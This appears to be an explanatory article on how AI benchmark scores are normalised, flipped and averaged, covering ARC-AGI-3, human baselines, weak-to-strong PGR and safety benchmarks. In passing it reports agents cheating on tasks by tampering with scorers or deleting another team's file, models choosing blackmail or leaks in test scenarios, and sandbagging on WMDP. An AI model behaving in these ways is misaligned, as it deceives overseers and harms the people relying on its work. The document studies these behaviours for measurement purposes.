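A model gets the whole bonus by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The scorer also caps each game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, so no game can exceed 100% and the bonus can only make up for weaker levels in the same game.

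ARC Prize says a score of 100% means that the AI was at least as efficient as the median human on every level, which is a little too strong. In a five-level game, a model that scores 115% on each of the first four levels and 70% on the last gets (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.70) / 15, which is exactly 100%, even though it took about 20% more actions than the median human on the last level.

ARC Prize reported that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to both human and AI scores. That is more than the 0.37% scored by the best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The effect could be much larger for a model that finishes many levels slowly, because changing the baseline multiplies every level score below the cap by the square of the ratio of the new baseline to the old. In the example above, that multiplier is 1.56.

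Models have since reached or come close to the ceiling. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. At these scores, the cap hides most of the difference between a model and the human reference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, one of the GPT-6 models, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On a level where a model uses 51.7% fewer actions, the uncapped score would be about 430%.

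How ARC Prize ran the model affected its score more than any of these scoring choices. At the same reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it saved, and 98.6% when OpenAI's system preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns. The results list shows GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the second kind of run.

### Is the "median human" a typical human?

The ARC-AGI-3 baseline is the median among people who completed a level, which excludes the many testers who did not. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games total 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) completed the whole game. The official scores come from harder games.

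A typical tester would therefore score well below 100%. The game sp80 is an extreme case. Only 2 of 12 people finished all six levels, and the median player completed two. Those two levels have weights of 1 and 2 out of a total of 21, so that player could not have scored more than about 14%, however efficiently they played.

The same problem is easier to see in the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, where the score is plain accuracy. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that every task in the final set was solved by at least two members of the public, so ARC Prize's leaderboard listed a "human panel" at 100%. But the designers had dropped any task that fewer than two people solved, so the panel was bound to get full marks.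 The paper also reports that, across individual attempts, people solved 66% of the test grids they tried.

A panel can score nearly 100% even if its members score much lower individually. Suppose nine people each have an even chance of solving any given task, independently of one another. The chance that fewer than two of them solve it is 10/512, or about 2%. If the panel gets credit for a task whenever at least two members solve it, the panel will score about 98% while its members average 50%.

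*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, argues that even 66% is too high for the tasks on which ARC Prize tests commercial models. From a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper, the post estimates that about 4.8 people on average solved each of these 120 tasks. Since 9 or 10 people tried each task, the average person would score 53% or less. The post suggests that easier training tasks raised the published averages. It also notes that the leaderboard's 98% for humans on the first ARC-AGI benchmark was one person's score, so the leaderboard's two human figures measured different things.

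Whether some models are above or below "human level" depends on which human reference is used. The table uses raw ARC-AGI-2 scores from ARC Prize's results list, with a floor of 0.

| Model | Raw score | Ceiling 100% (panel) | Ceiling 66% (average attempt) | Ceiling 53% (the post's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.4% | 42 | 64 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 61 | 93 | 116 |
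| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 96 | 145 | 181 |

The averages might have been higher with more time per task. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones.

A low human average can also come from ambiguous tasks, which would lower the ceiling for everyone. The forum post raised this possibility, and a later comment predicted that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, so at most a few tasks can require a lucky guess at the intended answer. In this case, a strong model's score was better evidence of the highest attainable score than the human data.

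Other puzzle benchmarks show a similar gap between the average person's score and what a group can solve between them. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people on the public evaluation tasks of the first ARC-AGI. They averaged 64.2% with three attempts per task, while at least one person solved 98.8% of the tasks. With a single attempt the average was 47.8%, so a fair comparison must give people and models the same number of attempts. *ARCANA* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, reports a human average of 69%, with at least two people solving 96% of the tasks. It keeps the other 4%, partly because whether two people solve a task depends on who takes part. For example, one puzzle was much easier for the participant who knew Kepler's second law.

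A panel score is good evidence that a test is solvable. The average person's score is the better choice for a chart line labelled "human performance", with a note on who was tested and how many attempts they had.

### Strong models as the ceiling

Some alignment research uses a model's score as full marks. One such measure comes from experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, which study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels training examples, with some mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They also train a copy of the strong model on correct labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2023 to summarise the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

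PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a linear normalisation with the weak supervisor's score as the floor and the score of the strong model trained on correct labels as the ceiling. A PGR of 0% means that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means that it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

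*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to test a new training method on the maths tests GSM8K and MATH. The method trains the strong model on only the weak model's most consistent answers, then has the strong model answer some of the questions that were left out. The table compares this method with ordinary training on weak labels.

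| Models and test | Floor | Ceiling | PGR points per accuracy point | Accuracy, ordinary → new method | PGR, ordinary → new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 75.7% | 3.7 | 62.4% → 72.9% | 51% → 90% |
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 80.4% | 18.0 | 75.2% → 81.5% | 7% → 121% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 12.2 | 16.8% → 21.8% | 66% → 127% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 10.6 | 27.2% → 35.2% | 36% → 121% |

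On GSM8K, the method raised accuracy by 10.5 points with the DeepSeek models and 6.3 points with the Llama models. In PGR, the Llama gain looks almost three times as large as the DeepSeek gain (113 points against 39), because the Llama floor and ceiling are so close together.

A small gap between floor and ceiling also magnifies noise. For the DeepSeek models on MATH, the gap is 8.2 points and the test had 500 problems, so each problem is worth 0.2 points of accuracy, or 2.4 points of PGR. The accuracy of 21.8% has a standard error of 1.8 points, or about 23 points of PGR. The floor and ceiling have errors too. If the three accuracies were independent, the standard error of the 127% would be about 36 points. The true standard error is probably lower, since all three models answered the same problems. Even so, the 127% is not good evidence that the method beat training on correct labels.

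Shi and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek test with about 5,000 problems. The same model's accuracy fell slightly, from 21.8% to 20.9%, but its PGR fell from 127% to 107%. Of the 13 models they tested both ways, seven were above 100% on the small test and only three on the large one. They attribute the lower PGR to the weak model's accuracy, which dropped from 11.4% to 9.3%, but that accounts for just over a quarter of the 20-point fall. The rest comes from the trained model doing worse and the ceiling rising from 19.6% to 20.1%.

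They conclude that the small test is representative enough. This is fair for the broad finding that the method beats ordinary training on weak labels, but not for claims about which models exceed 100%.

A PGR above 100% can be valid, because the "ceiling" comes from training one model on one set of correct solutions, and another way of training may work better. PGR is undefined if the strong model trained on correct labels only matches the weak model's accuracy, because the denominator is then zero. If it scores below the weak model, the denominator is negative, and a higher accuracy gives a lower PGR. Publishing the three accuracies next to the PGR would let readers spot such cases.

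### Ratios without a floor

Other researchers simply divide by the reference score. *How to train your model organism* (2026) is about models that researchers train to have a hidden flaw so that others can practise finding it. To check that the training has not damaged a model's general abilities, it divides the model's MMLU accuracy by the original model's and caps the result at 1.

Dividing the altered model's score by the original model's is linear normalisation with a floor of 0, although random guessing gets 25% on MMLU. If the original model scored 70% and the altered one did no better than guessing, the result would still be 0.36, but with a floor of 25% it would be 0. The difference is small for models that have lost little. A fall from 70% to 67% gives 0.96 with a floor of 0 and 0.93 with a floor of 25%.

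*Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) measured how much such choices matter in a test where AI systems write whole software packages. It applied four scoring rules to the same 522 tasks. Some rules set a floor at the number of tests an empty package would pass, which was above zero on 87 tasks. One rule used an uncapped ratio to a reference result, which reached 1.167 on one package because the two counts in the ratio need not cover the same tests.

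The average for LEGO, the method the paper proposes, ranged from 0.459 to 0.524 depending on the rule. Its lead over a rival method stayed between 0.102 and 0.106, and all four rules ranked the systems in the same order. The choice of rule therefore matters little for comparing systems within this study, but a reader who compared 0.46 from one paper with 0.52 from another might mistake a difference in rules for progress.

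### References that move

Reference scores can also go out of date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection compared versions of its Beam model during development. For each benchmark, Reflection set 0 at the score of a model it wanted to match or beat, and 1 at the score of a stronger model that served as the target. As development continued, it replaced the upper reference scores with those of stronger models.

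Suppose the references on a benchmark are 60% and 80%. A version of the model with a raw score of 75% gets a normalised score of 0.75. If a new target model raises the upper reference to 90%, the same version's score drops to 0.5. Reflection therefore warns that its aggregates are directly comparable only under the same set of references, and it keeps the references fixed whenever it calculates an aggregate and its confidence interval.

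It also doesn't clip scores that fall outside the references. With references of 60% and 80%, a raw 85% gets 1.25 and a raw 55% gets −0.25. Developers need to see both, because clipping would hide any progress past the target and any loss below the lower reference. But a small gap between the references still exaggerates differences. If two reference models score 70% and 72%, a version at 78% gets 4.0, and that result contributes 0.4 to an average of ten benchmarks. Reflection's confidence intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for uncertainty in the reference scores, so they would be too narrow for such a result.

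## How are scores turned round when lower is better?

Many safety tests count bad behaviour, such as successful attacks on a model, runs in which an agent cheats, or answers that a model makes up. The best model then has the lowest score. Before averaging such a score with an accuracy score, people usually flip it so that higher is better. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which raw score is the best possible is harder, as is knowing whether a model scored low because it was safe.

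### Four ways to flip a score

Suppose graders rate how harmful a model's answers are, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The table applies four flipping rules to ratings of 1, 2 and 4. The last column normalises the flipped ratings so that the worst possible rating becomes 0 and the best becomes 1.

| Rule | Rating of 1 | Rating of 2 | Rating of 4 | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | 0 | −1 | −3 | 1, 0.75, 0.25 |
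| −x | −1 | −2 | −4 | 1, 0.75, 0.25 |
| ceiling + floor − x (here 6 − x) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1, 0.75, 0.25 |
| 1/x | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1, 0.38, 0.06 |

The rule 1 − x suits fractions because it keeps the result between 0 and 1. The rule −x requires no bounds. Subtracting the score from the sum of the ceiling and the floor keeps a 1-to-5 rating between 1 and 5. The results of these three rules differ only by a constant, so the rules preserve the size of every gap and give the same result after normalising.

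The reciprocal, 1/x, changes the relative size of the gaps. The gap between ratings of 2 and 4 is twice the gap between 1 and 2, but after taking reciprocals it is half the other gap. Unlike subtraction, 1/x preserves ratios. It therefore suits times, where 20 seconds per task becomes 3 tasks per minute, better than ratings, where a 4 is not "twice as harmful" as a 2. It is also undefined when x is 0, the best possible score on many safety tests.

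Flipping swaps the floor and the ceiling. If someone normalises a score in the usual way and then subtracts the result from 1, the outcome is

1 − (x − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (ceiling − x) / (ceiling − floor)

The raw score that used to become 1 now becomes 0, and vice versa. Using the worst raw score as the floor and the best as the ceiling in the ordinary formula gives the same result without a separate flip. A harm rating of 2 then gives (2 − 5) / (1 − 5), which is again 0.75.

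### When ignorance is the best result

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Developers use it to check whether they have removed this knowledge from a model, so they want a low score.

On a benchmark where less knowledge is better, a model that only guesses should get the top score. If guessing gives a raw score of 25%, subtracting that from 100 gives the model only 75. The best raw score is 25% and the worst is 100%, so the right formula is 100 × (100 − x) / (100 − 25), where x is the raw percentage. A guesser then scores 100, and a raw score of 70% becomes 40.

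An easy mistake is to flip the score but not the bounds. If you flip 25% to 75% and then apply the usual 25% guessing floor, a model that guesses at random gets (75 − 25) / 75, or 66.7%, and a model that answers every question correctly gets −33.3%.

Scores well below 25% are harder to interpret. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, deliberately picks a wrong option on those, and guesses on the rest. Its raw score is (1 − k) / 4. The table compares such a model with three others.

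| Model | Raw score | Plain flip | Flipped and normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 40% of the answers and gives them | 55% | 45 | 60 |
| Knows nothing and guesses | 25% | 75 | 100 |
| Knows 40% of the answers and avoids them | 15% | 85 | 113 |
| Refuses every question | 0% | 100 | 133 |

The first and third models have the same dangerous knowledge, but the one that hides it gets almost twice the normalised score. Bad luck can't explain a raw score of 15% on a long test, since about 95% of random guessers would score between 22.3% and 27.7% on 1,000 questions. But a model with that score isn't necessarily hiding knowledge, because one that refuses 40% of the questions and guesses at the rest also averages 15%.

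Clipping the flipped score at 100 would stop models from gaining by scoring below chance, but it would also hide signs that something odd had happened. It seems better to publish the raw score and the share of refusals as well. Even these figures would not expose a model that knew all the answers and deliberately got exactly a quarter of them right. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and no rescaling formula can detect it.

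### Measures with the best value in the middle, or no worst value

Some measures have their best score in the middle of the range. Imagine a bias test that scores +100 if every answer follows a stereotype, −100 if every answer goes against it, and 0 if the two kinds balance. Changing the sign would only swap the two kinds of bias. The usual solution is to subtract the score's distance from the ideal from the largest possible distance. For a score x, this gives 100 − |x|, so 30 and −30 both become 70.

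When a test has several parts, the final score can depend on whether the parts are averaged before or after taking their distance from zero. If a model scores +40 on questions about gender and −40 on questions about age, averaging first gives 0, which becomes a perfect 100 when turned round. Taking the distances first gives 40 and 40, which average 40 and become 60 when turned round. The second method is better if each bias does harm on its own, as it normally would.

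But taking distances from 0 makes every model look somewhat biased, because chance variation in either direction counts as bias. If an unbiased model answers 100 questions and each answer is equally likely to go either way, its score has a standard error of 10 points. Its average distance from 0 is about 8, so it gets about 92 instead of 100. With 1,000 questions it would get about 97.5. The same model therefore scores lower on a test with many small parts than on one with a few large parts.

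Other measures have a best value but no worst one, so no raw score naturally becomes 0 after flipping. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is 1 at best, and average squared error is 0 at best, but both can grow without limit.

One option is to use the error of a simple baseline. The flipped score is then

1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

With a baseline error of 5, an error of 2 becomes 0.6, an error of 5 becomes 0 and an error of 12 becomes −1.4. Statisticians use the same idea in R², where the baseline is a forecast that always predicts the average. Readers only need to know which baseline the formula uses.

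Giving the worst model in the comparison a score of zero is riskier. Errors of 2, 3 and 5 become scores of 1, 0.67 and 0. If someone adds a broken model with an error of 102, the first three scores become 1, 0.99 and 0.97, and the differences between them almost disappear.

### How a tenfold difference becomes seven points

The AI security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries to finish a job. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

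The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan publishes the rate unflipped and notes that lower is better. The table adds a flipped score and the average number of runs per cheat, which is the reciprocal of the rate. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

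| Model | Cheating rate | Flipped score | Runs per cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 99.2 | 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 95.9 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 92.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 81.4 | 5.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 49.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 37.2 | 1.6 |

Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. After flipping, their scores are 92.0 and 99.2, which might make the models look similarly honest. Subtracting from 100 preserves the 7.2-point gap but not the ratio, and for rare failures the ratio is often what people need. If these rates held in use, a company that ran 10,000 tasks would have about 800 runs with cheating from Gemini 4 Neon and 80 from GPT-6.2 Astra.

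The case for the unflipped rate is even stronger when an attacker can try again. In a contest Gray Swan held in November 2026, people trying to get round models' safeguards succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Flipping the 0.3% gives an impressive score of 99.7, even though an attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of success, would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

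The complement (1 minus the rate) is more informative when good outcomes are the rare ones. If attacks succeed 98% of the time against one model and 99% against another, the two look almost equally bad, but the first resists twice as many attacks. The complement is also the right figure to average with accuracies and other scores where higher is better. An index can calculate with the complement and still print the original rate next to it.

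Small rates are also imprecise in relative terms. With 1,000 independent runs, a rate of 0.8% would mean 8 cheats and have a standard error of 0.28 points, which is about a third of the rate, though tiny next to the flipped score of 99.2. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, has a rate of 1.1%, and 1,000 runs would be too few to distinguish the two models reliably. Runs of the same scenario probably resemble each other, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

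### What happens if someone forgets to flip?

Forgetting to turn a score round can reverse a research finding, as the method of a well-known study of safety benchmarks shows. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether these benchmarks measure safety or merely how capable a model is. If more capable models automatically get higher "safety" scores, a company can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

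They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score. They calculated the correlation between that score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

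Before this last step, they redefined the safety metrics so that higher always meant safer. For example, they replaced the share of attacks that succeeded with the share that failed. A high positive correlation then suggests that a benchmark mostly measures capability, and a negative one means that more capable models behave less safely.

The correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. These results concern models from around 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and may not hold for current ones. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

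The study used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models. Subtracting a guessing floor from a safety benchmark's scores, or dividing them by the benchmark's range, keeps that order, so it would not have changed the 78.7%.

Flipping a score reverses the order of the models, so it changes the sign of the correlation but not its size. On a test where more capable models resist more attacks, the correlation between capability and the share of failed attacks might be +60%. If a researcher used the share of successful attacks by mistake, the correlation would be −60%. By the study's rule, the researcher would then conclude that models become less safe as they become more capable.

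The capabilities score is less vulnerable. If one of the 12 capability benchmarks were scored in the wrong direction, principal component analysis would give it a negative weight and the models' capabilities scores would stay the same. A plain average would not correct for the reversal.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks of agent safety by running up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and converted every score so that higher was better or safer. It also tested the models on fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone or leak information. Avoiding this behaviour had a correlation of −0.44 with a combined score on MMLU and GPQA, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. If the paper had used the rate of bad behaviour without flipping it, the correlation would have been +0.44, and a reader who mistook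 that rate for a safety score would have concluded that the more knowledgeable models tended to behave better.

The audit found its strongest adjusted link, +0.72, between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate test of harmful requests. Both measure how far models comply with such requests, so we would expect their scores to agree. If the audit had failed to reverse the scores on only one of the tests, the two would have seemed to disagree.

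An unexpected negative correlation can also come from having too few models. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and the ability to recognise harmless behaviour, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

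### Can a program work out the direction?

Someone who combines hundreds of benchmarks may not want to check the direction of each one by hand. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) faced this problem in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They gathered 1,918 leaderboards from the website Papers with Code to train a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark.

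Their program rescales each metric so that the lowest result in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then calculates the correlation between the metric and the leaderboard rank, where rank 1 is the best. A positive correlation means that higher values go with worse ranks, so the program replaces each value x with 1 − x. If a leaderboard has several metrics, the program averages them.

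This works well for a leaderboard with one metric, as about 85% of theirs have. If the site ranked the entries by that metric, the correlation always has the right sign. The method can fail for a second metric that conflicts with the first. Suppose a leaderboard ranks four models by accuracy and also lists their speeds, and the most accurate models are the slowest:

| Rank by accuracy | Tasks per minute | Rescaled speed | After the automatic flip |
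|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 | 0 |

Because high speeds go with bad ranks, the program treats lower speeds as better and gives the slowest model full marks for speed. Mule and colleagues also remove entries whose combined score disagrees with their rank, but this check would not catch the mistake, because wrongly reversing the speed scores makes the combined score agree with the rank.

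The same shortcut would be dangerous for safety tests. If someone ranked models by knowledge and inferred the direction of the blackmail test from that ranking, the negative correlation in Wang and colleagues' data would make the program treat more blackmail as better. A safety benchmark can be most useful when capable models do badly on it, so a person should set its direction from what it measures.

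### The model that refuses everything

When a harm score is flipped into a safety score, a useless model can score perfectly. AgentHarm gives a model points for each part of a harmful task that it completes, and Wang and colleagues subtract the average from 1 to get a safety score. A model that refuses every request, harmful or not, scores 1.0. So does a model that tries to help with everything but cannot finish any step, because the score does not take refusals into account.

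Of the 18 models tested on all three main benchmarks in the audit, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89. It was also among the weakest on GPQA, with 30.4%. On InjecAgent, which tests whether agents resist instructions that an attacker has planted in their data, it scored 0.32, the second-lowest result. The AgentHarm score alone can't show how much of the result came from caution and how much from inability.

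Flipping can also make technical failures look like safety. An answer that the scoring program can't read lowers the score on an ordinary test, but on a harm test it usually counts as harmless and raises the flipped score. On InjecAgent, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate attack success among valid outputs only, then check how much the result could change if all the invalid outputs were safe or all were successful attacks.

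Those limits can be far apart. Suppose 38.7% of a model's outputs are valid and attacks succeed in a tenth of those. The safety score among valid outputs is 90%. Across all outputs, the score is 96% if every invalid output is safe and 35% if every invalid output is a successful attack.

The opposite strategy can do well on a test of judgement. R-Judge shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

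F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results had a lower F1, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, which is chance level.

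The same remedy works for refusals if evaluators test both harmful and harmless requests and report both results. Reflection does this for its Beam model, which refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one that complied with everything would get the reverse.

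Averaging the two rates gives 50% for either of these useless models and 85.2% for Beam. With 50% as the floor, Beam's normalised score is 70.4. But the average gives the two kinds of error equal weight, and they may differ greatly in severity and frequency. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful and the published rates held, Beam would comply with about 11 harmful requests and fail to comply with about 1,830 harmless ones. The average doesn't show this difference, so it makes sense to publish both rates.

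Reflection also reports that Beam has the highest refusal rate among open-weight models on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no rival beats on both measures. This comparison is stronger than one based on refusals alone, but a model that refused everything would also be on the frontier, because no rival could beat its 100% refusal rate on harmful requests.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses a similar pairing. The Intelligence Index includes two scores from AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 open-ended questions. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would have no hallucinations, so it would get all 5 points for avoiding them but none of the 10 for accuracy.

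Artificial Analysis avoids flipping scores in one of its agent tests, AutomationBench-AA, which gives agents office tasks with objectives to complete and guardrails they must not break. An agent scores 0 for a task if it breaks a guardrail. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it completed. An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails but also scores 0. The drawback is that a 0 doesn't distinguish a harmful agent from an idle one, so anyone interested in safety still needs to see how often agents broke the guardrails.

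## How does the choice of scale change averages and rankings?

Averaging normalised scores amounts to taking a weighted average of the raw ones. Each raw score x adds x / (ceiling − floor) to a model's total, minus a constant that is the same for every model. The constants cancel when we compare two models. The normalised average therefore puts models in the same order as a weighted average of their raw scores, with weights proportional to

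1 / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is the guessing score and the ceiling is 100%, the range is 50 points on a two-option test and 100 on an open-ended one. After normalisation, a raw point on the two-option test therefore counts twice as much as a raw point on the open-ended test. A raw point counts 1.33 times as much on a four-option test and 1.11 times as much on a ten-option test. When Hugging Face introduced normalised scores, it noted that one can see the change as giving each benchmark a new weight.

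One argument for the extra weight is that it gives models equal credit for learning the same number of answers. Suppose a model learns the answers to 10 more questions in 100. Its score rises by 10 points on an open-ended test but by only about 5 on a two-option test, because it was already guessing half of those answers correctly. Counting each two-option point twice makes the two gains roughly equal.

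The weight applies to chance variation too. Longjohn and colleagues give the variance of a weighted average (the square of its standard error) as the sum of each test's variance times the square of its weight, plus terms for any correlation between the tests. If a model gets 70% on both a two-option test and an open-ended test, each with 164 questions, and the tests are independent, the raw average has a standard error of 2.5 points and the normalised average has one of 4.0. Four fifths of the normalised average's variance comes from the two-option test, which makes a real difference between models on the open-ended test harder to see.

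Changing the weights can change the order of models. Suppose one model leads another by 8 points on the open-ended test and trails by 5 on the two-option test, which puts it 1.5 points ahead on the raw average. After normalising, it trails by 10 points on the two-option test and is 1 point behind overall. The order flips whenever the lead on the open-ended test is between one and two times the deficit on the two-option test. A model that leads on every test stays ahead whatever the weights.

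### Hugging Face's two-model example

Hugging Face illustrated the effect on rankings with two hypothetical models and two very hard tests, one open-ended and one with two options per question. The last two columns of the table show the normalised average, first with scores below chance clipped to 0, as on the leaderboard, and then without clipping.

| Model | Open-ended | Two-option, raw | Two-option, normalised | Raw average | Normalised average, clipped | Normalised average, unclipped |
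|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 52 | 4 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 40 | −20 | 25 | 5 | −5 |

Model A leads on raw scores, but model B leads on the leaderboard's scores because of the clipping. Without clipping, normalising widens A's lead from 1 point to 7, because it doubles A's 12-point advantage on the two-option test.

Whether B should rank higher depends on why it scored 40%. Hugging Face calls this an unlucky random score. On a test of 100 questions, a guesser's standard error is 5 points, and the chance of getting 40 or fewer right is 2.8%. That is unusual for a single model, but the leaderboard includes more than 7,000, and if 1,000 of them were guessing, about 28 would score 40% or less. If B's score was bad luck, it is reasonable to treat both models as guessers and rank them by the open-ended test.

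With 1,000 questions, the standard error shrinks to 1.6 points, and a score of 40% is more than six standard errors below chance. A guesser would do that badly less than once in a billion attempts, so something other than bad luck must be lowering B's score. Neither average would be a good basis for ranking B until someone had found the cause.

### Scales set by the models themselves

The guessing floor depends only on the test. Some researchers instead use observed bounds, giving the worst model in the comparison 0 and the best one 1. This is convenient when a measure has no natural worst value. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) compares ten openly available language models on four data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. Some competitions use AUC, a measure of ranking quality for which higher is better. Others use prediction error, for which lower is better and which has no upper limit.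 Pinchuk reverses the sign of the errors and rescales the results for each competition and time limit to run from 0 to 1.

A competition's weight now depends on how far apart the models' scores are. In one competition, many models had errors within a few ten-thousandths of the lowest, 0.05619. If all the models' errors fell within a range of 0.001, that range would fill the scale from 0 to 1 and count as much as a wide range in another competition.

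A score of 1 can also represent different raw scores under different time limits. In a competition about bank customers, the best AUC was 0.9280 with a limit of 1,200 seconds, from gpt-oss-120b, and 0.9267 with a limit of 240 seconds, from MiniMax-M2.1. Each result becomes 1 on the scale for its time limit. The leaderboard uses each model's best normalised score across the time limits, so both models score 1 for the competition. If extra time improved every model by the same amount, the normalised scores would not change. Pinchuk does state that the scores are relative to the models in each setting.

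With observed bounds, adding a model can also change the order of the models already in the table. Suppose three models, again called A, B and C, take two tests, and a weak model D is added later.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Raw average | Observed bounds, without D | Observed bounds, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 80 | 66 | 73 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
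| D | 10 | 65 | 37.5 | – | 0.25 |

A ranks first on raw averages, B ranks first after rescaling, and C ranks first once D is added, although the raw scores of A, B and C stay the same. Before D was added, scores covered 20 points on the first test and 10 on the second, so rescaling made a point on the second test count twice as much as a point on the first. D's score of 10 widens the range on the first test to 80 points, so a point on the second test now counts eight times as much as a point on the first, which favours C.

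Voting theorists would say that this rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires the order of two models to depend only on how each test or measure compares those two, so adding or removing a third model must not flip them. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the condition to benchmarks. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can always meet it along with four others that seem just as reasonable: the method must accept any set of rankings, produce a consistent overall order, respect unanimous preferences and not simply copy one voter.

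Adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages if those averages use raw scores or scores normalised with fixed bounds. Arrow's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to these averages because they use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. However, someone has to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another.

Z-scores share the fault of observed bounds. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a model lies above or below the average of all the models:

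z = (score − mean of the models) / standard deviation of the models

The standard deviation here measures the spread of the models' scores, so each test's weight is 1 divided by that spread. *ScoringBench* (2026) compares models that make predictions from tables of data and ranks them by their average z-score across datasets. In the example above, B has the highest average z-score before D joins (0.08, against −0.04 for both A and C). After D joins, C leads with 0.79, ahead of B with 0.39 and A with −0.30.

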